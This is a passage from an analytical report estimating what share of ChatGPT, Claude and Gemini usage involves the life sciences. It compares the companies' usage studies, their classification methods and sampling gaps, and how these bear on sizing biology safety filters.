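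### What ChatGPT's categories can show

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a large 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji and colleagues, found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT use fell into three broad topics: practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT around 18 billion messages a week.

The study has no topic for biology or for science in general. The researcher's question about what a bacterial gene does would count as a request for specific information, along with questions about celebrities and train times. Her script would probably count as computer programming, and her request to polish an abstract would count as editing. A student's question about the same gene might count as tutoring. The total for any of these topics would mostly reflect messages that aren't about biology.

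Chatterji and colleagues also matched messages to O*NET, but used its list of 332 work activities instead of its full set of tasks. These activities are broad so that they apply across occupations. The study's main results combine them further, into activities such as getting information and documenting it, which biologists and lawyers both do. The list of 332 might identify some activities specific to biological research, but it would miss the reading, writing and coding that make up much of a biologist's use of a chatbot. The study therefore can't show what share of use is in biology, but it provides the total needed to calculate shares from other counts.

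### OpenAI's count of advanced science

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) uses a much stricter standard than the Economic Index. It counts a prompt in the hard sciences as "advanced" only if it is research-oriented and would take graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. A question about why two statistical methods disagree over which bacterial genes respond to fibre might qualify, but one about how bacteria digest fibre normally would not.

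The nearly 8.4 million advanced messages a week at the end of 2025 were up from 5.7 million at the start of the year. Comparing the later figure with the 18 billion messages a week in July gives

8.4 million / 18 billion ≈ 0.047%,

or about one message in 2,100. The two numbers come from different dates, which makes the result slightly too high. If advanced messages grew steadily through the year, there would have been about 7 million a week in July, or 0.04% of the total.

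The share of users is larger. The advanced messages came from nearly 1.3 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users:

1.3 million / 800 million ≈ 0.16%.

That is about one user in 600. OpenAI cites a UNESCO figure that about 0.1% of the world's population, or roughly 8 million people, are scientists. If all 1.3 million users were scientists, they would be about a sixth of the profession. The real proportion must be lower, since OpenAI's group also includes engineers and doctoral students.

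Most of what these researchers ask ChatGPT apparently doesn't count as research, although the opening of OpenAI's report describes them as users who "focus on" advanced mathematics and science. They send six or seven advanced messages a week. They also send nine requests a week for an overview of some subject, compared with 1.5 for typical users, so at least some of those requests must fall outside the advanced category. OpenAI says they send about 3.5 times as many messages as the baseline. If the baseline is the average of about 26 a week implied by the July totals, they send around 90, and only about 7% of their messages are advanced science. Some of the other messages will be unrelated to work, such as requests for recipes, but some will be the emails, basic explanations and small coding problems that research also requires.

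OpenAI charts this group's use by discipline, but biology's share of all ChatGPT use can't be very large whatever the breakdown. If every advanced message were about biology, the share would be about 0.05%. If a quarter of them were, it would be about 0.01%, which is still around 2 million messages a week.

The report gives no error rate for the classification, and the share is so low that wrongly labelling one ordinary message in 2,000 as advanced would roughly double the count. A consistent error would affect the trend less than the level, provided that the method and the mix of messages stay the same.

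### Whether the share rose or fell

OpenAI presents the 47% growth in advanced messages as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Whether science became a larger part of ChatGPT use depends on how fast everything else grew. If total messages grew by a factor of *G* over 2025, the share of advanced science changed by a factor of

1.47 / *G*.

The share rose only if total use grew by less than 47%. If total use doubled, for example, the share fell by about a quarter.

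The share very probably fell. Chatterji and colleagues found that total messages grew more than fivefold in about a year to the middle of 2025. That period covers only half of the one OpenAI measured, but growth would have had to slow abruptly for the total to rise by less than 47% over 2025. The share most likely fell because ChatGPT's newest users were less likely to be scientists than its earlier ones. Anthropic noticed the same pattern among its customers, whose early adopters tended to have technical uses.

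Science can become more dependent on AI even as its share of usage falls. Advanced messages still increased by 2.7 million a week. A developer needs the number of requests, not their share, to estimate how many legitimate ones a stricter biology filter might block. News reports can make the same data look like a boom by quoting only the percentage growth, or like a decline by quoting only the share.

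### Why 7% and 0.05% don't conflict

Anthropic's share for August 2025 is almost 160 times OpenAI's. The two figures differ in several ways, and the effects of those differences multiply, so the ratio doesn't mean that Claude users do 160 times as much science.

The level of difficulty probably matters most. Anthropic's science group includes any conversation that resembles a scientist's work, however simple, while OpenAI counts only requests that need graduate-level expertise. Anthropic's data suggest that a graduate-level requirement excludes most conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that the average prompt on Claude.ai took about 12 years of education to understand, roughly the end of secondary school. Even when people used Claude to produce an academic paper, only 15% of the prompts read at a doctoral level or above, according to the June report. Reading level is an imperfect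 guide to difficulty, though, since a short, plain question can be very hard to answer.

People's choice of model also suggests that the science group mixed demanding research with many ordinary questions. Paying users can choose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models in that study, and they tend to do so for harder work. Business Data Solutions reports that they used it 4.4 percentage points more often than average for computing tasks, but only 0.9 points more often for science tasks. Scientists may also have had other reasons for staying with the default model.

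The two companies also include different fields. Anthropic's group includes economics, psychology and other social sciences, which OpenAI's definition of hard science excludes. OpenAI's definition includes mathematics, which Anthropic counts with computing.

The companies' users also differ. Around a third of Claude.ai conversations in late 2025 involved computing tasks, while Chatterji and colleagues classified about 4% of ChatGPT messages as programming. A product that attracts so many programmers probably attracts more scientists too. The companies also use different units, with Anthropic counting conversations and OpenAI counting messages. The first Economic Index study removed conversations with no connection to any job before matching the rest to tasks, which increased the share of every remaining category.

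A rough calculation shows how quickly such differences add up. Suppose that half of Anthropic's science group is natural science, that one in 20 of those conversations is advanced by OpenAI's definition, and that advanced science is a quarter as common on ChatGPT as on Claude. These factors are invented, but none of them is extreme:

7.4% × 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/4 ≈ 0.046%.

The result is almost exactly OpenAI's share. Other combinations would match it equally well, so the calculation can't show which factors are responsible. It does show that both figures can be accurate, and that comparing them is almost no help in judging which company's models scientists prefer.

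A broad measure like Anthropic's is the better starting point for estimating how many people ask about biology at any level, while a narrow one like OpenAI's is better for estimating how much professional research relies on these models. Neither is a good estimate of how many requests a biology filter would affect, because a filter responds to the content of a request and can block requests from a student who would never appear in OpenAI's count.

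### Health questions are a separate category

The broadest measures of biology can also include questions about people's own health, which are far more common than questions about research. About 6% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. This broad category is more than 100 times as large as OpenAI's count of advanced science. On Claude.ai, a cluster of requests for medical and healthcare guidance made up at least 1% of conversations in August 2025, and Americans made such requests 1.29 times as often as the global average.

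Most of these requests aren't life-science queries in the sense of biology, biomedical research or closely related laboratory work. Someone who asks whether more fibre would help their constipation wants advice about their own body, while the gut-bacteria researcher wants to know how a process works in general. They may use many of the same words, so a classifier that relied on vocabulary would struggle to separate the two requests. Handa and colleagues found that advice on gastroenterology and digestive health, which is very close to the researcher's subject, was among the requests people used most for learning.

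O*NET only partly separates healthcare from science. It puts doctors, dietitians and pharmacists in healthcare groups, so a question about medication should count as healthcare rather than science. But a question about why fibre causes bloating could match a task done by a dietitian, a biologist or a teacher.

Even if a classifier rarely mistakes health questions for biomedical research, its errors could outnumber the real research messages. If 6% of messages concern health and the classifier mislabels one in 50 of those as biomedical research, the errors make up 0.12% of all messages, more than twice OpenAI's total for advanced science and mathematics. A study that reports a biology share needs to state how it treated health questions, and ideally give them their own category to reduce these errors.

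The day of the week can provide a rough check on how many queries counted as "biology" are personal health questions. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, while work-related use fell. Medical questions were among the subjects that gained at weekends. A count of "biology" that peaks on Saturdays therefore probably includes a lot of health questions. The check needs only aggregated data, but it isn't conclusive, because students revise at weekends and some lab work continues then too.

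Some requests are both scientific and health-related. A patient with a rare cancer may read research papers and ask detailed questions about a mutation, and a doctor may ask how a drug works before prescribing it. Any rule for separating the two categories will misclassify some of these requests. It makes sense to report health questions separately when describing scientific use, but a developer making a decision about a biology filter has to count them too, because a patient whose question is blocked is also worse off.

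## Finding out what life scientists ask for

The share of usage that concerns biology doesn't show whether researchers wanted help with their grammar, their statistics or a failed experiment. The three studies published in autumn 2026 are more informative because they sort scientific requests by the kind of work involved. But they cover science in general, and most of their percentages are averages over biologists, engineers, mathematicians and many others. Each company also studied only its own products.

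### How each study found its scientists

For Google's study, Codreanu and colleagues took about 15 million anonymised interactions from general traffic on the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode (the chat feature of Google's search engine) and applied three filters. The first removed educational use and anything unrelated to work. The second kept only requests that matched occupations in which research is common. Many people in those occupations aren't scientists, so the third kept only requests that fit a definition of research based on the OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard guide to measuring research and development. The manual defines research as creative, systematic work that adds to knowledge and has an uncertain outcome. The number of scientific requests left after filtering is much smaller than 15 million.

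Each filter could remove some real biology requests. The gut-bacteria researcher's question about what a gene does could look like homework, and her request to fix a broken script could look like a programmer's. If she asked how to check a new batch of growth medium, the third filter might reject that as routine testing, which the manual doesn't count as research. The remaining requests are probably a purer but less complete sample of research than the science group in Anthropic's Economic Index.

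Anthropic also began with ordinary traffic, though only from personal subscriptions. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study and its appendix, explains that one classifier identified scientific research sessions and a second assigned each one to a field, a subfield and a task in SciNet. Lukas Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, created this database of scientific work with Cristian Alamos. It has 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. Althoff and Alamos used a language model to write task descriptions in the style of O*NET, and checked them against thousands of papers and a public collection of laboratory protocols. The final sample contained 128,914 sessions from Claude's chat and office-work products and 78,135 from Claude Code. It left out Claude Code sessions that software had started without a person taking part.

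Unlike O*NET, SciNet assigns a field by the subject of the research, whatever tool the researcher uses, so the script that compares bacterial genes would count as biology.

Liao and colleagues studied 1,819 people who had enrolled in an OpenAI programme for scientists, so OpenAI didn't have to search for them. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme gives researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity free access to the company's frontier models. Applicants must prove where they work and describe their research and how they intend to use the models. Once accepted, they can invite up to four colleagues. The participants sent more than 580,000 scientific messages during a summer pilot, or about 320 each. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, these messages came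 from ChatGPT's chat and work modes and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automated tool labelled the messages by research activity, and the research team saw only the labels.

### How often the labels are right

Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels. The classifier chose the correct field for 83%, the correct subfield for 74% and the correct task for 69%. About half of the transcripts still contained wording from their labels, which made the test easier. Among the rest, the classifier chose the correct task for 64%.

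Errors of this size tend to make fields look more alike than they are. If the 17% of sessions with a wrong field were spread evenly over the other 33, a field with a true share of 1% would appear to have

1% × 0.83 + 99% × 0.17 / 33 ≈ 1.3%,

while one with a true share of 10% would appear to have about 8.8%. Real errors are probably less even. A classifier is more likely to confuse biology with medicine or chemistry than with history, so boundaries within the life sciences may be less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

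Anthropic also repeated its analysis using only the sessions where the classifier rated its own confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, about 60% of the sample. The study's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04, which is reassuring about the broad pattern, although a classifier can give wrong labels high confidence ratings. Results for SciNet's eight broad kinds of work should be more accurate than results for single tasks, since a session assigned the wrong task will often still be assigned the right kind of work.

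### Which fields use the models most

Anthropic compared each field's share of research sessions with its share of the world's researchers. Larger fields generally had more sessions. The correlation between the two shares was 0.79 on a logarithmic scale, so the number of researchers accounts for about three-fifths (0.79²) of the variation between fields. For Claude Code, the correlation was 0.62, and the number of researchers accounts for less than two-fifths (0.62²) of the variation.

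Computer science accounts for much of the difference. It has 4.3% of researchers but had 11.9% of Claude sessions (2.8 times its share of researchers) and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions (7.6 times). Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences also had a larger share of Claude sessions than of researchers, while chemistry and medicine had a smaller one. Medicine still had the third-largest share of Claude sessions, at 7.7%. 박 connects the lower use in chemistry and medicine to the time that chemists spend in laboratories and medical researchers spend with patients.

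Computational biology, in which people study living things mainly by analysing data or building models, and computational neuroscience were among the subfields with especially heavy use. A total for biology may therefore mostly reflect a minority of biologists. If one biologist in ten is computational and has ten sessions a month, while the other nine have one each, then 10 of the 19 sessions come from someone who writes code, and the total is a poor guide to the typical biologist.

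The models' abilities may also explain some of the gap between fields. Anthropic had a language model score how well AI could do each research task. For tasks scoring in the top fifth, the share of Claude sessions was about twice the share of research time, and the share of Claude Code sessions was about four times as large as the share of research time. Anthropic concluded that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and less on the problems they find hardest. This evidence is somewhat circular because it relies on a model's scores rather than measured performance, but test results also fit the conclusion. When OpenAI launched its programme for academics in July, its best models scored 83% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 31.5% on a test of complex biological data analysis. The tests may not be equally hard, but these results would give a biologist more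 reason to use the models for mathematics than for complex data analysis.

Comparisons between countries and occupations are less specific. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific occupations account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and that countries with more scientists use it more for science, but neither result distinguishes life scientists from other scientists.

Liao and colleagues compared biology with six other fields: chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. The study's best-known percentages are averages over all seven fields, and biology could differ a lot from them. For example, if a quarter of the participants were biologists who used 40% of their messages for reading, and everyone else used 24%, the average would still be 28%, the figure OpenAI reports.

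### Reading, writing and data analysis

The table compares each kind of work's share of Claude sessions with its share of researchers' time, as estimated by SciNet. A ratio above 1 means the work makes up a larger share of sessions than of time. The last row is 100% minus the named categories.

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Ratio | Claude Code sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
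| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 | 48.1% | 1.7 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 17.6% | 1.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 | 11.9% | 0.4 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 0.6 | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| Four other categories | 20.7% | 18.6% | 0.9 | 20.3% | 1.0 |

These figures are averages across all fields, from mathematics to the humanities. Drafting manuscripts was the most common task on both products, making up 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions.

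"Research time" here excludes teaching, reviewing and other duties, which SciNet estimates take 63.4% of a researcher's time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves under 15 hours for research, about four of which would go to gathering data. The estimates come from a database built with a language model. A survey in which biologists recorded their own hours would be better evidence, particularly because time at the bench must vary widely between a geneticist who analyses public data and one who breeds mice.

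OpenAI's participants used ChatGPT mostly for reading and learning (28%) and for writing and communication (27%). Liao and colleagues calculated the percentage of each person's scientific messages that fell into each category, then averaged those percentages across people, so a person with 50 messages counted as much as one with 5,000. Pooling the messages could give a very different result. If one scientist sends 900 messages, 10% of them about reading, and another sends 100, 60% of them about reading, the average share is 35%, but only 15% of all the messages concern reading. OpenAI's method is better for describing a typical participant, and pooling is better for describing the traffic that a filter has to handle.

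The high share for writing is more credible because it comes from records of use. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, said in Nature's report on the study that most journals allow AI help if authors declare it, but few authors do (the report is summarised in Chinese in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). A researcher who counted declarations in published papers would therefore miss most of this use.

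The studies differ on how common data analysis is. It is the largest category in Anthropic's study. But according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), OpenAI's earlier report on scientific use, from January 2026, found that most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations. Google's findings are closer to Anthropic's, with scientists using Gemini mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

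| | Codreanu and colleagues | Anthropic | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 15 million Gemini interactions before filtering | 207,049 research sessions | More than 580,000 scientific messages |
| Whose records | Users of the Gemini app, AI Mode and the API | People with personal Claude plans | 1,819 academics in a free programme |
| Unit behind the main results | Interactions | Sessions | Each scientist's share of messages |
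| Categories | A task list from MIT FutureTech | SciNet | Eight research activities |
| Most common uses | General analysis, coding, manuscripts | Data analysis and writing | Reading and writing |
| Asking for ideas | No single headline figure | 4.2% of Claude sessions, 2.1% of Claude Code sessions | 68% of scientists, at least three messages each |
| Survey | More than 600 scientists | 528 scientists, mostly in life and health sciences | 251 participants |
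| Life sciences | Covers specialised biology models | Heavy use in computational biology, light use in medicine | Biology is one of seven fields |

The companies' results disagree partly because their categories differ. OpenAI has a separate category for writing research software, and the gut-bacteria researcher's broken script would probably go there. Anthropic categorizes work by its purpose, so the same script would probably count as data analysis. If OpenAI counted coding messages about experimental data as analysis, the two companies' results would look more alike.

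The results also depend on whether a study counts messages or sessions. Suppose the researcher sends ten messages about three papers and then, in the same chat, four asking for help with a paragraph that discusses them. She also gives a coding agent six instructions for analysing her data. In OpenAI's study, her 20 messages would count as 50% reading, 20% writing and 30% software. Anthropic gives each session only one label. If the classifier labelled the chat as writing, her reading would not be counted, and the coding session would count as much as the whole chat. Anthropic's four unnamed categories together make up less than a fifth of Claude sessions, so any separate category for reading must have a smaller share than in OpenAI's study. But people may read just as much with Claude and then write in the same session.

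Message counts also grow when people follow up on an answer. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for the answer to be clarified, checked or changed after about a third of their requests. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Within the same kind of task, people followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise. A hard immunology question could therefore add more messages than an easy one, even if each represents one problem.

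Some of the remaining differences between the studies come from their samples. A high proportion of Claude's users are programmers, and Anthropic's study includes statistics and economics, where much of the work is analysing data. OpenAI's participants all work at universities, where people write papers and grant proposals. Writing takes up a large part of life scientists' use, and this finding depends least on how each study was designed, because all three rank writing near the top. It remains uncertain whether biologists use chatbots more for reading or for analysis.

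### Asking for ideas

Anthropic classified only 4.2% of Claude sessions under ideas and hypotheses, while OpenAI reported that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of people.

OpenAI counted anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study. Three messages are less than 1% of the average participant's 320. If 68% of the 1,819 participants had sent exactly three each, ideas would have made up

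1,819 × 0.68 × 3 / 580,000 ≈ 0.6%

of all the messages. The real share was probably higher, since some people will have sent many more. But the 68% figure alone doesn't show that ideas are a large part of use, any more than the share of people who visited a library three times last year shows how many hours they spent there.

The messages in this category also differed in how much of the thinking the scientist had already done. In about 36%, the scientist had an idea and wanted ChatGPT to improve it. In another 35%, the scientist asked for help with a specific question. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose research questions in only about 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often let the model make suggestions when they were exploring a direction, but usually supplied the question or idea themselves once they had something specific in mind.

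Anthropic's figure for the share of sessions spent developing ideas may be too low. According to EconoTimes, the company said people may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as another task. A biologist who asks for a chart of gene activity may go on to discuss what an odd pattern in it means, and the whole session still counts as data analysis. Anthropic also suggested that some scientists prefer to have their own ideas, or think AI isn't yet good at producing them. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product designed for researchers, ideas made up 8% of sessions, nearly twice the share on ordinary Claude. The result can therefore depend as much on which product is sampled as on which question is asked.

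The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas as most important for research results, with data gathering second. People seldom use Claude for either, but the survey and the usage data cover different groups. Most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, while the Claude sessions came from all fields and included a great deal of computer science. Life scientists may have good reason to rank data gathering highly, since for them it often means months of experiments. To show a mismatch between what matters to biologists and what they use AI for, Anthropic would need to compare their answers with sessions about biology.

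### Where specialised models fit in

Chatbot records don't cover the specialised AI models that biologists also use. For example, AlphaFold 2, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and researchers can run it without opening a chatbot. To measure the use of such models, Codreanu and colleagues listed more than 2,600 of them, in fields from protein structure to weather forecasting, and examined how often academic papers cited them. They also surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said they used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Nearly half said they used some form of AI every day.

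The study found that scientists used Gemini for general work such as coding, analysis and preparing manuscripts, while they used specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things in a particular field. The gut-bacteria researcher might use a specialised model to predict the shape of an enzyme that breaks down fibre, then ask a chatbot for a script that compares it with 50 similar enzymes. Only the script would appear in the chatbot's records, so a classifier might be unable to detect that a prediction came first.

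Codreanu and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as economic complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. The example fits that description, but the finding that the models do different jobs would also be true of two unrelated tools, like a microscope and an email program. It would be stronger evidence if people who start using AlphaFold then use a chatbot more for science than similar colleagues who haven't started using it.

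Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. They appear months or years after the work, and researchers may use a model many times without publishing anything. A drug company may run a protein model every day and never cite it. Still, the inventory shows that biologists who rarely appear in chatbot data may use AI often.

### Help at the laboratory bench

Wet-lab work means experiments with cells, liquids and chemicals rather than work on a computer. A biologist might ask a chatbot to adapt a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) or work out why an experiment failed. Of Anthropic's published figures, the one for data gathering comes closest to measuring such requests. But it also includes purely digital work, such as collecting data from websites, for which people may use Claude more than the time share would suggest. Use was lower where gathering data meant physical work,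 as with clinical and biochemical data. Most physical tasks were in the lowest fifth of Anthropic's scores for AI ability, and people hardly used Claude for those.

The low use is easy to misread because the study compares sessions with time. A researcher can spend 20 hours growing bacteria and preparing samples without having anything to ask. If her cultures then stop growing, she might learn from a five-minute chatbot session that she stored an ingredient badly. That session could save her a week, but it would count the same as one in which she asked for a better title for her paper. A small share of sessions therefore shows that people seldom ask about this work, but it is poor evidence of how much the answers are worth to them.

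Some requests for wet-lab help probably also end up in other categories. If a scientist pastes in a table of measurements and asks why half of them are zero, the cause may be a mistake at the bench, but the session looks like data analysis. If she asks what earlier papers did about the same problem, it looks like reading the literature. Counting these requests would require separately asking the classifier whether the user was planning, carrying out or troubleshooting a physical experiment.

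SciNet is detailed enough to describe many laboratory tasks, but the sample is too small to measure most of them. Anthropic's 128,914 Claude sessions average about 18 for each of the 7,262 tasks, and a typical laboratory task would have fewer because drafting manuscripts takes up a large part of the total. Anthropic also reports results only for groups with enough separate accounts. The classifier gets about a third of tasks wrong, so unless it improved, even a much larger sample would leave the numbers for a specific procedure doubtful.

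Safety filters could also have affected what biologists asked. Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, around the start of the study period. A laboratory used to getting answers from a weaker model may have stopped asking biology questions or taken them elsewhere, and may not have returned by the end of September.

The best evidence so far that people ask about protocols comes from individual accounts. In Rockefeller University's *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, a researcher describes finding ChatGPT useful for improving simple protocols such as RT-PCR, a common method for detecting RNA. ChatGPT also got the proportions of chemicals in a reaction wrong and didn't correct the mistake when the researcher challenged it. Both experiences are plausible, but they don't show how common such requests are.

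Demand for this help may grow. The scientists in Google's survey reported a longer backlog of hypotheses that nobody had tested, because AI had sped up the work that comes before an experiment. Anthropic's projections have a similar limit. In its scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and could rise about 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. A simple formula shows why. If physical work takes up a fraction *p* of a project, and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

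1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *s*).

When physical work takes up half of the project's time, making the rest three times as fast makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and no improvement in the rest can more than double the overall speed. Once the rest is faster, a biologist gains more from an experiment that works the first time than from a faster draft, and would have more reason to ask a model about experiments.

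### Criticisms of OpenAI's study

Nature's report on the OpenAI study included two criticisms of its method. One was that nobody had read the messages to check whether the automatic labels were right. This was to protect privacy, but OpenAI could have tested the classifier without letting its staff read everything, for example with synthetic transcripts, as Anthropic did. It could also have asked some of the 1,819 participants to label a few of their own messages, since they know best whether they were reading, planning or checking a result.

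The lack of a check matters more for some results than for others. Reading and writing lead by enough that they would probably stay on top even with a moderate error rate. Requests to refine an idea are much harder to tell apart from requests for a new one, and two careful people might disagree about how to classify many of the messages.

The other criticism was that the participants already wanted to use AI. They had applied for a free subscription and explained what they would do with it, and many may have been invited by a colleague. Colleagues probably have similar habits. But even if every participant belonged to a group of five who behaved identically, the study would still have about 364 independent groups, and the margin of error for the 68% who asked for ideas would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 5. Self-selection is the larger problem, because a bigger sample from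 the same programme would still consist of people who already wanted to use AI.

OpenAI reports that in June and July 2026, the fifth of researchers who used its tools most within each field requested long tasks more often than other researchers did. Work that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of their requests, compared with 3.5% for the rest. A study of heavy users will therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary biologist requests work of this size.

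Scientists in general are less positive about AI than those in OpenAI's survey, where 98% of those who answered the question expected it to speed up discovery in their field. In a Nature poll of 1,907 scientists, nearly 48% felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive, while 31% thought it was having a bad effect on research and 23% a good one. These results don't directly contradict each other, since someone can expect faster discoveries and still dislike the technology. But the people who chose to answer Nature's poll aren't a random sample of scientists either, and those with strong objections to AI may have been especially keen to respond.

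EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that participants thought the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. For writing research software, they estimated 2.83 times as long. But the most commonly named difficulty, chosen by 45.4%, was the time spent checking and correcting answers. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the participants' estimates of their own productivity, because people judge it poorly and AI enthusiasts especially so. Google's respondents estimated that they saved just under seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would mean they did about 47 hours' worth of work, or 1.2 times as much. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap can't all be attributed to enthusiasm, but it is large enough that neither number should be treated as a measured gain.

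The survey also has too few respondents for comparisons between fields. Liao and colleagues asked how long it would take, with AI, to make a discovery that would take ten years without it. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected it within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. If the 250 respondents were spread evenly over seven fields, each field would have about 36, and a result of 31% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, much larger than the 3-point gap between mathematics and computer science.

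Other critics objected to how the participants used ChatGPT. More than a quarter had used it to assess manuscripts, which worried Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. Anthropic leaves reviewing out of its main sample, so its study can't show whether Claude users do the same. Bik also feared that scientists who get their ideas from AI will end up working on the same popular topics. In 許's account, Chris Liao responds to the question of ideas but not to the two criticisms of the method. Liao said that AI had already helped scientists work faster, but that its effect on ideas, including how many of the ideas it produces end up in finished papers, was an important open question. Answering it would require comparing conversations with the papers that came out of them, but OpenAI's team couldn't see the ideas in the messages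 or which ones laboratories went on to test.

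## Checking who and what is missing

Leaving a group of users out of a study always lowers its count of life-science requests, but it can raise or lower the life-science share. The share comes out too low if the missing users ask about biology more often than those included, and too high if they ask less often.

Suppose consumer traffic is 60% of everything a developer's models handle, and 5% of it concerns the life sciences. If *w* is the consumer part of the total, *c* is its life-science share and *u* is the share in the traffic nobody has counted, the overall share is

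*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *u*.

If *u* is 1%, the overall share is 3% + 0.4% = 3.4%. If *u* is 15%, the overall share is 3% + 6% = 9%. The second result is more than two and a half times the first, even though the consumer figure is correct in both. The range widens if consumer traffic is a smaller part of the total.

| Life-science share of the unseen traffic | Overall share if consumers are 60% of traffic | Overall share if consumers are 30% of traffic |
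|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 9% | 12% |

A larger consumer sample makes the estimate of *c* more precise but gives no information about *u*. Even *w* depends on whether it is measured in people or requests, since consumers make up a smaller share of requests than of people.

### Drug companies and other employers

Anthropic's consumer studies leave out the many drug companies that use these models under business contracts. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences aiming to push AI into biotech* listed Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk among the firms that had started using Claude by October 2025. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* includes testimonials from executives at AstraZeneca and Genmab. Testimonials are good evidence that a company is a customer, but they reveal little about how much its scientists use the product.

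The missing companies make the count of life-science requests too low, but not necessarily the share, because banks, retailers and law firms are missing too. For example, if drug and biotech firms send 5% of business traffic, and the life sciences account for 60% of their requests and 0.5% of other businesses' requests, the life-science share of business traffic would be about 3.5%. That is below the 5% assumed for consumers.

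The companies' absence also affects what life scientists appear to ask for. Neowin reports that Anthropic's corporate partners spent much less time on clinical documentation, and that Anthropic supplies sample prompts for preparing regulatory documents. If the gut-bacteria researcher took a job at a drug company, she might stop asking for help with grant proposals and start asking about trial reports. Consumer data would show that her grant requests had stopped, but would not include her new requests.

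Some academics are also moving out of the consumer data. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats on a Team plan (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Its study of scientists covered August and September but included only personal plans, so a researcher who accepted the offer would have dropped out of the sample partway through. Anthropic intends to extend the programme well beyond 10,000 seats. Future consumer studies could then find fewer scientists because more of them get Claude through their laboratory.

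Zero-retention customers are even harder to include, and the new monitoring systems for them won't necessarily change that. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that automatically monitors for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and sends warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic's staff don't need to review these warnings. Some of the companies that helped design the system have rules restricting who may see drug-safety reports.

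OpenAI's zero-retention safety system sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic designed its system to count conversations about immunology.

### Scientists who reach a model through other software

A biologist can use Claude without an Anthropic account. Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to store experimental data, announced in October 2025 that it was connecting Claude to its platform. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, builds Claude into its AI product. Academics also use Claude through the API, since Anthropic's AI for Science program gives researchers free API credits, with a focus on biology.

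Because of these products, the consumer data understates life-science use, and including API traffic would only partly correct this. If 5,000 scientists use one company's software, the AI developer may see only one customer. Clio excludes clusters with too few accounts, so it could then remove even a very large cluster of laboratory requests. As with coding agents, the software's requests may also look more like programming than biology.

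Dedicated science products cause a similar undercount. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app with ready-made tools for genomics, protein research and drug chemistry, among other fields, so biologists probably make up a larger share of its users than of Claude's users overall. Anthropic kept Claude Science separate from the main sample in its study of scientists. This was reasonable for describing ordinary Claude use, but it probably lowered biology's share of the sample.

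Even a study of Claude Science would cover only part of the work, because the app runs on a laboratory's own computers and sends Claude only the context it needs for each step. Large datasets can therefore stay where they are. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, told Mackenzie that this appeared to happen more than with regular Claude and was a benefit for people concerned about privacy.

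Session counts also don't measure how much work the app can do. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, used Claude Science to build a system whose agents read thousands of papers and write long reviews. One such review used to take his team up to two years, and he now has about ten of them.

### Models that leave no chat record

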